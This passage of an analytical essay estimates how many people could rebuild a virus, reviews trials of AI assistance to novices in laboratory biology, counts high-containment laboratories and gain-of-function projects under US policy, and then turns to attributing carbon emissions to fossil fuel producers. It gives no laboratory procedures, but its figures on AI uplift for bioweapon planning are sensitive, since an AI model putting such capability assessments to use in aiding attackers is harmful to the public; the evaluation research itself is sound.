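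The Soviet Union had plenty of trained scientists but still needed a huge organization to build biological weapons. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti 2025), a GovAI report, cites Ouagrham-Gormley's estimates that the Soviet program cost about $35 billion and the American one about $700 million. These sums paid for much more than the ability to grow a virus, including large-scale production, so a small group would need less money.

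Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with sarin gas in 1995, is closer to the kind of actor Esvelt has in mind. Righetti cites a figure of about $60 million in today's money for the cult's spending on weapons of mass destruction. Seiichi Endo, a virologist with graduate training, led its biological work. Despite this money and expertise, the cult failed several times to make biological weapons and turned to sarin instead.

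Esvelt draws nearly the opposite lesson from Endo. Scientists had not yet assembled any virus from synthetic DNA when Aum was active, and he thinks that someone with Endo's training could assemble many viruses today. He adds that Aum was trying to produce and spread large amounts of agents that do not pass from person to person, which is a different task from copying a contagious virus. This is a fair reason not to apply Aum's failure directly to his count, but it doesn't answer the point about organization, because a secretive group could still waste a skilled member's talents.

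He replies that scientists now write detailed instructions so that others can do without tacit knowledge. His paper *Delay, Detect, Defend* cites evidence that other laboratories typically reproduced an advance from a leading laboratory within a year and adapted it to other uses within three. Undergraduates and other people with moderate skills could reproduce it after five years, and high school students after 12 or 13.

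Esvelt also describes a test in his own laboratory. A second-year graduate student who had never done virology needed to make part of a virus for her research, and she succeeded using published instructions without his help. Esvelt acknowledges that an anecdote isn't data. The student had already worked with cell cultures for a couple of years, and he considers that skill very hard to learn alone. Her success supports his view that trained biologists can move into virology, but it isn't evidence that an untrained person could.

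Esvelt's estimate of 5,000 includes only one in every 400 people with relevant doctorates, so the disagreement is narrower than it first appears. Tacit knowledge is a strong objection to counting everyone who can read the instructions, but to reject Esvelt's estimate, critics would need to show that most of those 5,000 people lack the skill.

### Other estimates of the skilled share

Righetti separately estimated how many people could rebuild a virus. He began with about 150,000 people worldwide who have doctorates in laboratory biology and enough money to try, fairly close to the 100,000 left after the first step of Esvelt's calculation. He also compared several estimates of the share who would succeed in a working laboratory.

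| Estimate | Share of trained doctorates who could succeed | If applied to 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Esvelt, 2021 | 5% | 5,000 |
| Survey of biosecurity experts | About 11% | 11,000 |
| Righetti | About 20%, with a range of 5–50% | 20,000 |
| Panel of 12 experts, 2024 | 55–75% | 55,000–75,000 |

The other estimates are all higher than Esvelt's 5%, which suggests that his was cautious, as he intended. But all of them are judgments that nobody has tested on a sample of biologists, and answers in the survey differed by several orders of magnitude. The estimates also concern slightly different groups. For example, the survey figure allows for people who would give up early, while the panel considered only "highly skilled" individuals.

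Righetti's 20% of 150,000 people gives 30,000, the same as Esvelt's later figure. Both estimates are about influenza, and they start from different data, so the match is mildly reassuring. It would be more reassuring, but Righetti discussed his report with Esvelt, and both men had to guess the most important input.

Righetti's headline figure is higher, at 89,000 people (90% interval 23,000 to 405,000), and includes people without biology doctorates. He assumes that about 1% of 20 million people with bachelor's degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics could succeed in a laboratory, and about 0.1% of 200 million others. He then reduces the totals to allow for practical failures and arrests. His summary table labels the input for arrests as the share of people the authorities would catch or stop, but the text defines it as the share who would succeed.

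Multiplying the rounded inputs in that table gives about 150,000 people instead of 89,000. Only about 20,000 of them have biology doctorates. The rest come from multiplying very large groups by tiny chances of success. The total is therefore closer to the expected number of successes if everyone tried than to a count of people who have the skill now.

The count of capable novices could also grow almost ninefold if they are allowed a year instead of three months. The typical expert in the survey thought that 0.8% of people with science or engineering bachelor's degrees would succeed after three months of effort, 3.5% after six months and 7% after a year.

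### Trials of AI help for novices

AI could enable more people to assemble or enhance a virus by teaching them what they would otherwise learn from a mentor. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). Answering questions is different from working in a laboratory, and researchers have begun to test whether AI's answers help people do laboratory work.

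*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial. The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory. They worked alone, using a harmless virus, on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence.

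The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI along with the internet. The other 76 had the internet but no AI. The companies' extra safety filters were off, so blocked answers probably don't explain the results. Staff who judged the work did not know which group each participant was in.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
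| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The difference in the core tasks could easily have been due to chance. The advantage in cell culture was larger but narrowly missed statistical significance. It was significant among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, where 79.7% of those with AI completed the task, compared with 62.5% of those without it. People with AI also finished that task about six days sooner and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked across four tasks.

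In a later analysis that pooled the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.6, so AI may have reduced the chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubled it. Participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping them. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, possibly because novices learn more from watching someone do a task than from reading a description of it.

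The trial could easily have missed a real effect because so few people finished. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they observed, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

Outside forecasters were also too optimistic about the novices. Biology experts and superforecasters (people with strong prediction records) expected completion rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that their estimates of biological risk moved closer together after they saw the results and one another's forecasts.

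The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks and did not ask anyone to combine them into one project, so the completion rates don't mean that about 6% of novices could assemble a virus on their own. More than half of the novices without AI learned cell culture in eight weeks without a teacher, though Esvelt considered it very hard to learn alone. Most then failed at other tasks. Prior training in cell culture may therefore be a less important barrier than he assumed in his calculation, and skill in the later steps a more important one.

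Smaller laboratory trials are even less conclusive. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares tests of whether AI helps people with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, lists two from 2025. Anthropic ran one with eight people and found no evidence that AI helped. In the other, which had ten people, those with AI did somewhat better, but the group was too small to draw a conclusion.

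The same comparison lists much larger effects when people answer questions or write plans. In a 2026 trial of 57 novices, AI made them 4.16 times as accurate on biology questions. Anthropic found that people planning a biological attack scored 2.53 times as high with its Claude Opus 4 model as people without it, and 1.70 times as high with the weaker Sonnet 4. Opus 4 was also one of the models available to the novices in the eight-week trial, so a large gain on written tasks can evidently occur with little or no measured gain in laboratory work.

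The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the newest developer assessment, comes from the American AI company Reflection and describes a small trial in which novices had five hours to write a plan for rebuilding a virus. Some used the company's Beam model and others used Moonshot's Kimi K3. Reflection concluded that neither model materially helped novices, but the trial does not support that conclusion because it was too small for statistical significance, one participant's result was far from the others, and nobody did any laboratory work. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

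### How much AI could raise the count

Righetti's report includes a scenario in which AI enlarges the group more than tenfold, from 89,000 people to 981,000 (90% interval: 206,000 to 4.87 million). The scenario assumes that AI raises the success rate from 1% to 11% for people with science or engineering bachelor's degrees and from 20% to 40% for people with biology doctorates. Almost all of the increase comes from people without biology doctorates, because there are so many more of them.

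He says this would follow if AI passed a certain threshold, but he doesn't claim that it has. Part of the threshold is a trial in which AI enables an extra 10 in every 100 science or engineering graduates to rebuild a virus within three months. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, completion was 1.4 percentage points lower with AI. But the 95% interval for the core tasks extends to a rise of almost 11 points, so the trial does not quite rule out a 10-point rise, even on its easier tasks.

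The models in that trial are now more than a year old. Developers have since released much stronger ones, and people have had more practice using AI. The results are good evidence that AI did not turn many novices into competent virologists in the summer of 2025, but poor evidence of what the best models can do for novices now.

Trained people may gain more from AI than novices, because they can recognize wrong answers and ask better questions. Hong and colleagues suggest this is one reason AI has helped professional researchers but did little for the participants in their study. If AI raised the share of people with cell culture training who could assemble a virus from one in twenty to one in ten, Esvelt's count would double to 10,000, even with no novices included.

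The benefit of AI also depends on whether people work alone, and a count of individuals would miss most of it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, finds that individuals mainly gain information and help with troubleshooting but still have to do the physical work. Organized groups can combine that information with the skills and equipment of several members. State programs may gain proportionally less because they start with more expertise, but even a small improvement could matter when they have specialists and advanced facilities to use it.

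AI could affect virus enhancement mainly by helping experts. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that AI agents could help them generate and test many more biological designs, and could also make specialized tools easier for novices to use. The laboratory trials so far have measured how well people repeat established procedures, so they can't be used to estimate how many more people could do original research of this kind.

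## Counting the laboratories and projects that work on dangerous pathogens

Laboratories should be easier to count than skilled individuals, because high-containment work requires special buildings, most researchers publish papers, and governments keep records of the projects they fund. Depending on the source, the world has between 43 and 110 laboratories at the highest containment level, BSL-4, and probably several thousand at BSL-3. Scientists published about 7,000 papers between 2000 and mid-2022 on making pathogens stronger or weaker. In 2025 the US government suspended about 40 projects because they might be dangerous gain-of-function research. But no one has published a count of the groups that have enhanced a pathogen able to cause a pandemic, the number that matters most for the risk.

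### How many BSL-4 laboratories there are

No international register of high-containment laboratories exists, so researchers compile their own lists. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* (Garbuglia, Zulian and colleagues, 2026) cites three totals for BSL-4 laboratories: 43 from the World Health Organization, 69 from the Global BioLabs mapping project, and 110 from a study by Muluneh and colleagues. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* (Merler, Ajelli and colleagues, 2013) gives a total of 38 for 2010 and 2011.

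Some of the difference comes from laboratories that are not yet operating. The 69 laboratories include sites under construction or planned (Medical Xpress, 2023). Medical Brief's *More than 100 labs studying deadly viruses, mapping project finds* gives 51 existing laboratories from the same Global BioLabs report, so the other 18 were unfinished or only planned. These presumably include the four that India had announced (Global BioLabs, 2023).

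| Source | What it counts | BSL-4 laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| Merler and colleagues | Laboratories in 2010–2011 | 38 |
| WHO | Laboratories worldwide | 43 |
| Global BioLabs | Operating in 2023 | 51 |
| Global BioLabs | Operating, under construction or planned in 2023 | 69 |
| Muluneh and colleagues | Facilities in 34 countries | 110 |

Planned sites can't explain the figure of 110, which is well above even the 69. Muluneh and colleagues may have counted separate units within one building. *Biosafety Level-4 Laboratories in Europe* (2013) describes eight BSL-4 facilities in the European Union that contained at least 20 subunits, an average of at least 2.5 each. At 2.5 units each, the 51 operating laboratories would contain about 128 units, which is more than 110.

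But extra units would not add countries. Muluneh and colleagues found BSL-4 laboratories in 34 countries and Global BioLabs in 27, so at least seven countries must be on the longer list for some other reason, such as newer data or a looser definition. Muluneh and colleagues also place 46% of their laboratories, or about 51, in the WHO's European region, which is as many as Global BioLabs found operating worldwide. The Global BioLabs figure of 51 is probably the best count of working BSL-4 sites, though it is now three years old.

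Counts of BSL-4 laboratories in the United States differ much less when unfinished and unconfirmed sites are excluded. Garbuglia and colleagues are concerned that the Federation of American Scientists reported 12 in 2008, while the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, reported five. But the federation's 12 included three under construction and two whose status it hadn't confirmed. Another count, from 2007, listed 11, including four under construction. Both lists therefore had seven confirmed working laboratories, two more than the GAO's. According to Merler and colleagues, the American total was 10 by 2010 or 2011, about what one would expect if most of the unfinished laboratories had opened.

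A count can also rise because it covers more kinds of laboratories. Global BioLabs reported 59 laboratories in 2021 and 69 in 2023. Its founders began with a narrow group of laboratories and told Popular Science that they wanted to add BSL-4 laboratories that work only on animal pathogens (*Regardless of COVID-19's origins, experts say it's time to tighten up biosecurity*). If the 2023 edition added any, some of the ten new entries may be laboratories that already existed in 2021.

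### BSL-3 laboratories and the institutions that house them

BSL-3 laboratories are harder to count because there are many more of them, and many are in hospitals. Muluneh and colleagues found 3,515 in 149 countries, 47.1% of them in the United States. Merler and colleagues did not have an official world total. They gave a figure of several thousand BSL-3 laboratories in one passage and "more than 1,500" BSL-3 and BSL-4 laboratories combined in another.

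Even for the United States, published figures differ more than tenfold. Schuerger, Abdulla and Puglisi (2022) give the lowest in *Mapping Biosafety Level-3 Laboratories by Publications*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They counted institutions and compared their result with two earlier counts of laboratories, by the GAO and USA Today.

| Source | What it counts in the United States | Number |
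|---|---|---|
| Schuerger and colleagues | Institutions that published BSL-3 work in English, 2006–2021 | 148 |
| USA Today | BSL-3 and BSL-4 laboratories | Over 200 |
| GAO | BSL-3 laboratories registered to handle certain listed pathogens | Over 1,300 |
| Muluneh and colleagues | BSL-3 laboratories | About 1,660 |

Most of this spread arises because the counts use different units. A university can have a dozen BSL-3 laboratories, and several research groups can share one set of rooms, which an auditor might record as one laboratory or as several. The GAO's total is about nine times the CSET total, so an average of nine laboratories per institution would reconcile them if both covered the same institutions. The two don't cover exactly the same institutions, because a laboratory that works only on unlisted pathogens doesn't have to join the register, and one that never publishes doesn't appear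 in CSET's data.

Schuerger and colleagues searched about two million English-language articles for phrases such as "BSL-3" and "biosafety level 3". They then looked in each matching article for the institution whose laboratory had done the work, and checked the results by hand. They preferred missing a laboratory to listing one wrongly. Their country figures add up to 435 institutions in 58 countries and territories, including four in Russia that appear in the text but not in the table. China has the second most, with 69, followed by India with 18.

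Brazil gives some idea of how many laboratories this method misses. CSET found five Brazilian institutions. But Vinhas, Oliveira and colleagues (2025) report in *The Role of BSL-3 Laboratories in Pandemic Preparedness* that the health ministry had set up 12 BSL-3 laboratories under a plan that began in 2002, and that newer data show 13. They suggest that the laboratories published little because they spent the COVID-19 pandemic on diagnosis. That can explain only part of the gap, since CSET's search went back to 2006. Many of these laboratories probably mainly diagnosed tuberculosis and other diseases and had little research to publish.

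The same problem affects comparisons between countries. Schuerger and colleagues think much of the American lead comes from federal grant rules, which require researchers to publish and often to describe their methods in detail. The United States surely has more BSL-3 institutions than Britain, but CSET's ratio of 148 to five is hard to believe.

Some records count people instead. Merler and colleagues report that 10,639 workers in the United States had official approval to handle the listed pathogens and toxins in 2010. That is twice Esvelt's 2021 estimate of how many people worldwide could assemble most known viruses, but it counts people with legal access, many of whom may never have worked with a virus.

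### Why containment level is a poor guide to enhancement

Most high-containment laboratories diagnose disease, monitor outbreaks or study natural pathogens. Over 60% of BSL-4 laboratories are government-run public health institutions that mainly work on human health, according to Global BioLabs. Foreign donors have paid for many of the BSL-3 laboratories in Africa and Central Asia so that doctors there can identify tuberculosis.

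The most worrying enhancement work probably takes place outside BSL-4 laboratories. Merler and colleagues considered modified influenza viruses the main pandemic threat. They note that Ebola and Marburg viruses, which require BSL-4, often kill the people they infect but spread too inefficiently between people to be likely to cause a global outbreak.

The best-known enhancement experiments involved influenza. By 2011 two research groups, at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands and the University of Wisconsin, had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread between ferrets, whose lungs resemble human lungs. Members of a US advisory board first recommended that journals publish the papers with some details removed. According to Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024), this proved impractical, and they had to choose between full publication and none.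 Both papers were published in full in 2012.

Both groups worked in enhanced BSL-3 laboratories. They would have been among thousands of others in a count of BSL-3 laboratories, and a count limited to BSL-4 would have left them out. Filippa Lentzos, a co-founder of Global BioLabs, accepts this criticism of her map and told Popular Science that BSL-4 laboratories are "the very tip of the iceberg".

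Global BioLabs has since added enhanced BSL-3 laboratories (BSL-3+) and found 57. All were active except a planned site in Brazil, and Europe had the most, with 21. This list is more useful than the other two for finding experiments like those on ferrets, but it still lists buildings rather than experiments, and researchers in many of these laboratories study animal diseases in their natural form.

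It may also be incomplete. George Mason University's *Continuing to Track the Labs that Handle the Most Dangerous Pathogens* (2022) describes BSL-3+ laboratories as increasingly popular for high-risk research but notes that there is little guidance on their design. Without an agreed standard, laboratories with the same precautions may call themselves either BSL-3 or BSL-3+.

### Seven thousand papers

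Counting publications gets closer to what laboratories do. For a second CSET study, *Understanding the Global Gain-of-Function Research Landscape* (2023), Schuerger, Batalis and colleagues looked for papers in which scientists had made a pathogen more or less able to cause disease. They included changes to how severe the disease is, how easily the pathogen infects or spreads, and which hosts it can live in.

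Biologists on the team picked out papers that fit the definition and used them to train a machine-learning classifier. The team then ran the classifier on PubMed, a database of about 37 million biomedical citations and abstracts, and found about 7,000 likely papers from 2000 to mid-2022. The biologists analyzed a representative sample of 488 to estimate what the whole set contained.

About half of the papers cover only loss-of-function research, which weakens a pathogen rather than enhancing it, often to make a vaccine. Schuerger and colleagues included this research because scientists use the same procedures to enhance pathogens as to weaken them, and often can't predict which result they will get. They estimate that 29% of the papers reported both gains and losses, and that losses were nearly twice as common as gains. If the papers reporting only losses outnumber those reporting only gains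 by two to one, about 53% of the total, or 3,700 papers, reported any gain of function.

Many of those gains would not worry anyone. In one of the study's examples, researchers infected mice with a bacterium that does not naturally infect them, to study how it behaves in an animal. Scientists also routinely adapt influenza to mice so that they can test drugs. A virus that has become better at infecting mice has gained a function, but it isn't necessarily more dangerous to people.

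The biologists looked up the containment level that US guidelines recommend for each of the pathogens in the sample, which gives some indication of how dangerous they were.

| Recommended level for the pathogen | Share of sampled papers | If applied to 7,000 papers |
|---|---|---|
| BSL-1 | 1% | 70 |
| BSL-2 | 58% | 4,060 |
| BSL-2 with extra precautions | 10% | 700 |
| BSL-3 | 25% | 1,750 |
| BSL-4 | Under 1% | Under 70 |

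The remaining papers used pathogens with no assigned level. Fewer than 70 papers on BSL-4 pathogens appeared in more than 22 years, barely one for each of the 51 operating laboratories, and some of those papers will have reported only weaker viruses. This supports the view that most BSL-4 laboratories do no enhancement work, or at least publish none.

About a quarter of the papers involved a pathogen in the two highest categories, but this isn't the share that created a pandemic risk. The BSL-3 group includes tuberculosis, which is already widespread. The biosafety level also describes the pathogen before the experiment, so it doesn't show how dangerous the resulting pathogen was. Schuerger and colleagues covered all pathogens and did not separately count those that might cause a pandemic.

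Ferrets feature heavily in the debate, but only 2% of the sampled papers involved infecting them, which would be about 140 of the 7,000. This estimate is based on only about 10 papers, so the true total could easily be half as large or nearly twice as large. Researchers also use ferrets to test vaccines and drugs, and few of these papers are likely to resemble the two H5N1 studies.

The number of papers can't be converted directly into a number of groups. One laboratory may publish dozens of papers, and about 67% of the papers involved more than one institution. Researchers at American institutions contributed to 53% of the papers and researchers at Chinese institutions to 21%, with some papers counted for both. The search also missed work in other languages and anything companies or governments did not publish.

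### Projects that met a legal definition

A government that restricts a kind of research has to decide which projects the restriction covers. The United States has done this several times since the ferret studies, and the number of projects covered has depended mostly on the definition it used.

In October 2014 the Obama administration paused federal funding for certain gain-of-function experiments on influenza and on the SARS and MERS coronaviruses. A review framework replaced the pause in 2017. It applied to enhanced potential pandemic pathogens, which are those that result from making a pathogen more transmissible or virulent. In the years that followed, the health department's review committee examined only three or four projects.

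That number was small partly because the definition was narrow and partly because the committee reviewed only projects that funding agencies referred to it. The number could have been too low if agencies referred too few projects. But the projects it counted were the kind most people have in mind when they worry about a laboratory starting a pandemic.

In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order with a much wider definition. NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025), a notice from the National Institutes of Health, which funds most American biomedical research, repeats the order's list of seven outcomes:

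- making an agent or toxin more harmful
- disrupting immunity or a vaccine's effectiveness
- making it resist treatment or evade detection
- making it more stable or better at spreading
- changing which hosts or tissues it can infect
- making people more susceptible to it
- creating or rebuilding an extinct agent

A project had to seek or achieve at least one of these, and the research had to be capable of causing "significant societal consequences". Without the second condition, the list would cover a good part of the 3,700 papers in CSET's data that reported a gain, including many of the experiments in mice.

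NIH announced in June 2025 that it would suspend projects that met the definition and end funding for those in certain foreign countries. It gave grant holders 12 days to check their own work for projects it had missed. In July it suspended about 40 projects. NIH's principal deputy director, Matthew Memoli, wrote to the White House flagging another 172 for possible suspension, according to Treatment Action Group's *TAG statement on suspension of TB funding over White House gain-of-function fictions* (2025).

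The list of suspended projects was longer than the one NIH's specialists had prepared. OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause* reproduces a statement in which NIH said that staff at its infectious disease institute had identified projects that might fall under the definition, then "inappropriately" judged which ones did and shortened the list. Memoli ordered them to submit all of the projects for a temporary pause, with a final decision to come later.

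According to NIH, the 40 were possible cases, and officials had not yet decided how many met the definition. A broad first list makes sense if the aim is to avoid missing anything dangerous, but it is close to useless as a count of dangerous projects, because the specialists' judgment was the step that would have separated those from the rest.

Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for tuberculosis research and so had an interest in getting the money back, counted at least 22 tuberculosis projects among those suspended. Officials had flagged 12 of the 22 for conferring resistance to treatment. The group replied that most of the suspended studies used common techniques to find out how the bacterium already resists drugs or evades the immune system, and that some were attempts to weaken it. It also cited a Washington Post report that Memoli had added nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies that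 NIH's reviewers considered safe.

Reason (2025) reported that critics of gain-of-function research also objected to the list, because it included work on bacteria and fungi that posed minimal risk to the public. The list probably does include the wrong projects, since campaigners both for and against the research think so.

Officials had examined three or four projects under the 2017 framework. In 2025 they suspended about 40. Adding the other 172 would bring the total to about 212, more than 50 times the number examined under the framework. Nobody has suggested that dangerous research grew by nearly that much.

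### The July 2026 policy

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps the seven outcomes but changes which projects count as dangerous gain-of-function research. A project now qualifies if it has a "substantial risk" of producing one of those outcomes, even if the researchers don't intend it. The susceptible hosts can now be animals or plants as well as people. The consequences can also be economic, such as trade losses for an important farm product, so an experiment on a crop disease could qualify even if it poses no risk to human health.

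The policy also creates a second category, "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, for projects that experts consider reasonably likely to lead to one of the outcomes. The government won't fund dangerous projects, but it may fund potential ones after an independent board has reviewed them and confirmed that they don't meet the stricter definition.

Earlier rules relied partly on lists of pathogens, while the new policy asks researchers and institutions to judge the risk of each project. That should catch a dangerous experiment on an unlisted pathogen, but it makes the count of dangerous projects depend more on who judges them. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter controls, said the policy could be anywhere from too permissive to too restrictive, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed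 Reviews*. The American Society for Microbiology objected that the categories are broad enough to impede work on infectious disease, CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reported.

Researchers also have reasons to declare too much or too little. They can lose federal funding for up to five years if they fail to recognize and report dangerous work, which should encourage them to declare doubtful cases. But declaring a case means writing a full risk assessment and waiting for a review that may take 90 days, so some will prefer to redesign the experiment or drop it.

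NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice from late July, kept the projects flagged in 2025 on hold until the agency had its own rules for carrying out the policy. It gave no new total. The government had set a deadline of October for creating the review board and November for issuing guidance.

Better figures may follow, because the board must report publicly each year on its recommendations. Institutions that receive federal money for life sciences must also tell their main funding agency each year about any such research they do with other money. But the agencies may treat those details as confidential business information, and institutions with no federal funding are only encouraged to follow the rules. The policy also doesn't prohibit purely computational work, unless it involves a foreign country or organization of concern.

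### Groups that have enhanced a potential pandemic pathogen

No reliable range exists for the number of groups that have enhanced a potential pandemic pathogen. The two ferret groups are the minimum. The three or four projects reviewed under the 2017 framework probably overlap with them, and they include only research with American health funding. The 56 active BSL-3+ laboratories aren't a firm maximum, because some enhancement work may take place elsewhere and several groups can share a laboratory. The public evidence is consistent with anything from a handful of groups to a few dozen, but that range is a guess and leaves out secret work.

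Even the minimum of two depends on how enhancement is defined. The altered H5N1 viruses spread between ferrets, and nobody can ethically test whether they would spread between people. The count would be zero if the definition required proof of spread in humans, and it could include many experiments if making a virus grow better in an animal were enough.

CSET's 7,000 papers would be a good place to start a proper count. Specialists could pick out the experiments that made a potential pandemic pathogen more transmissible or more virulent and group them by the laboratory that led the work. They would have to agree on borderline cases, but because the experiments are already complete, they wouldn't have to predict the results, which Schuerger and colleagues found scientists often can't do.

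Estimates of accident risk depend on the missing number because they multiply the risk at one laboratory by the number of laboratories. Merler and colleagues cite an estimate of a 0.3% chance of an accidental release per laboratory per year. At that rate, ten laboratories would have about a 26% chance of at least one release in ten years, and 57 would have about an 82% chance. The 0.3% is uncertain, and most releases would not start a pandemic. But without knowing whether ten laboratories do this work or 57, nobody can say whether a release within a decade is fairly unlikely or likely.

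## Counting the companies, countries, plants and people behind emissions

Emissions are much better documented than research on dangerous pathogens. Companies and governments publish how much coal, oil and gas they produce and burn, and researchers can convert those amounts into carbon dioxide fairly accurately. It is harder to decide whose emissions they are. The same carbon dioxide could be attributed to the company that extracted the fuel, the country where it was burned, the power plant that burned it, or the person abroad who bought what the electricity helped to make.

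The number behind half is the smallest number of entities that together account for half of a total. It is simpler than the effective number, which also reflects how unequal the shares are. For fossil carbon dioxide emissions, the number behind half is three countries, or about 32 fuel-producing companies. For greenhouse gas emissions overall, it is roughly 850 million people.

### From barrels to tonnes of carbon dioxide

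Carbon Majors' *Methodology* explains how researchers calculate the emissions of each fuel producer. They start with production figures from annual reports and regulatory filings, and use outside sources for national companies that publish nothing reliable. They multiply the amount of each fuel by an emission factor, which is the carbon dioxide that burning one unit releases. They set the factor slightly low to allow for fuel that ends up in plastics and similar products. Then they add emissions from the company's own operations:

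emissions = production × emission factor + flaring + venting + methane leaks + own fuel use

Flaring means burning off unwanted gas, and venting means releasing the carbon dioxide that processing plants remove from natural gas. The emission factors are 371.4 kilograms of carbon dioxide per barrel of oil, 53.4 kilograms per thousand cubic feet of gas, and 1.2 to 2.7 tonnes per tonne of coal, depending on the type of coal.

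ExxonMobil is a good example because it publishes its output in detail. Its *Upstream production data* lists production of 2.449 million barrels of oil and other liquids and 7.734 billion cubic feet of gas a day in 2023.

| Step, for 2023 | Oil and other liquids | Natural gas |
|---|---|---|
| Production | 894 million barrels | 2,823 billion cubic feet |
| Carbon dioxide from burning it | 332 million tonnes | 151 million tonnes |
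| Carbon dioxide from flaring, venting and own fuel use | 7 million tonnes | 13 million tonnes |
| Methane leaks, as the equivalent in carbon dioxide | 18 million tonnes | 42 million tonnes |

Before rounding, these add up to 562 million tonnes, which matches ExxonMobil's 2023 entry in the database. The database leaves methane out when it calculates shares of global emissions, so ExxonMobil's share is based on the remaining 503 million tonnes, which is 1.33% of the world's carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and cement that year.

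About 86% of ExxonMobil's total emissions come from customers burning the fuel it sold, compared with nearly 90% for the whole database. ExxonMobil's share is lower because it sells a lot of gas, which leaks more and needs more processing than oil or coal.

The method counts only fuel that a company extracts itself, so ExxonMobil's total excludes crude oil it buys from others and refines, which would otherwise be counted twice. For cement makers, the database counts the carbon dioxide that limestone gives off when heated but not the emissions from the fuel that heats it, since it already attributes those to a coal or gas producer.

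Carbon Majors uses the same factors for every company and acknowledges that its allowance for plastics and similar uses may not fit each one. The leak estimates have a bigger problem because they depend only on how much a company produces. If ExxonMobil fixed every leak in its gas fields, its entry would barely change. The database is therefore good for ranking producers by size, but it can't show which of them run cleaner operations.

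### Thirty-two companies, or 33

InfluenceMap's *Carbon Majors 2024 Data Update* traces 80% of the world's fossil and cement carbon dioxide in 2024 to 166 producers. Saudi Aramco is the largest, with 4.28% of the world total, followed by Coal India and China's CHN Energy with about 3.9% each. The 20 largest account for 41.8%.

| Year | Companies behind half of emissions |
|---|---|
| 2005–2013 | Over 40 each year |
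| 2019 | 38 |
| 2020 | 32 |
| 2023 | 36 |
| 2024 | 32 |

According to InfluenceMap's report, 38 fossil fuel companies were responsible for half of global CO2 emissions in 2019. Inside Climate News also reported 38, but Earth.Org's *32 Fossil Fuel Companies Responsible for Half of Global CO2 Emissions* (2026) gave 36. Earth.Org probably used the 2023 figure by mistake, since Irish Examiner's *Only 32 fossil fuel firms account for half of world’s CO2 emissions* gives 36 for "a year earlier" (2023).

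The count was also 32 in 2020, so this figure isn't a record low either. World emissions fell sharply in the first year of the pandemic, but most of the producers' cuts came from smaller companies, so the largest ones had a bigger share of what was left. The smaller companies recovered in 2021 and the count went back up.

In the company shares that InfluenceMap publishes for 2024, the 32 largest companies add up to 49.6%, so it takes 33 to pass half. Adding up the shares in the Carbon Majors report for 2023 gives 34 companies instead of the published 36. By this method the number fell by one between 2023 and 2024, while the published count fell by four, from 36 to 32.

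The published count of 36 companies may be out of date. It first appeared in InfluenceMap's *Carbon Majors* (2025), which gave slightly lower shares than the 2023 report now shows. For example, the share for the five largest state-owned companies was 17.4% and is now 17.6%. The shares were apparently revised upward without a recount of the companies.

A difference of one or two companies matters little for climate policy, but a supposed trend of four companies in one year matters because it made headlines. Companies near the cutoff each account for about 0.6% of world emissions. Raising the estimate of world emissions by 1% would therefore add a company to the count, even if no company's emissions had changed.

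### Mergers

InfluenceMap attributes the growing concentration to mergers and to the largest companies producing more. According to EIA, the US government's energy statistics agency, oil and gas companies spent $234 billion on acquisitions in 2023, the most since 2012 when adjusted for inflation. The two biggest deals were ExxonMobil's purchase of Pioneer Natural Resources for $64.5 billion and Chevron's purchase of Hess.

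When one company buys another, the database moves all of the acquired company's emissions to the buyer, including those from before the deal. Hess had its own entry in the 2023 report but is missing from the 2024 one, while Chevron's emissions rose 18%. Chevron didn't complete the purchase until July 2025, so the database seems to have counted Hess's output as Chevron's for a year when Hess was still independent. The same probably happened when ExxonMobil bought Pioneer. Repeating the ExxonMobil calculation with its 2024 production gives 651 million tonnes, but the database has 677 million. Pioneer's output in the months before the deal closed would explain much of the gap.

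The combined share of world emissions from ExxonMobil, Chevron and ConocoPhillips, which bought Marathon Oil, rose from 3.12% in 2023 to 3.73% in 2024. The increase of 0.61 points is about the share of one company near the cutoff. Without it, the number of companies behind half of emissions would have stayed at 34 instead of falling to 33. Mergers could therefore explain the whole drop, although some of the increase came from new wells. ExxonMobil's production in Guyana, for instance, rose from 172,000 to 279,000 barrels a day.

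Mergers can't explain all of the longer-term fall from 38, since the largest companies have also been growing. Almost two-thirds of the 32 companies had higher emissions in 2024 than in 2023, compared with only 28% of those in the smaller half of the database.

### China's coal as one producer or 28

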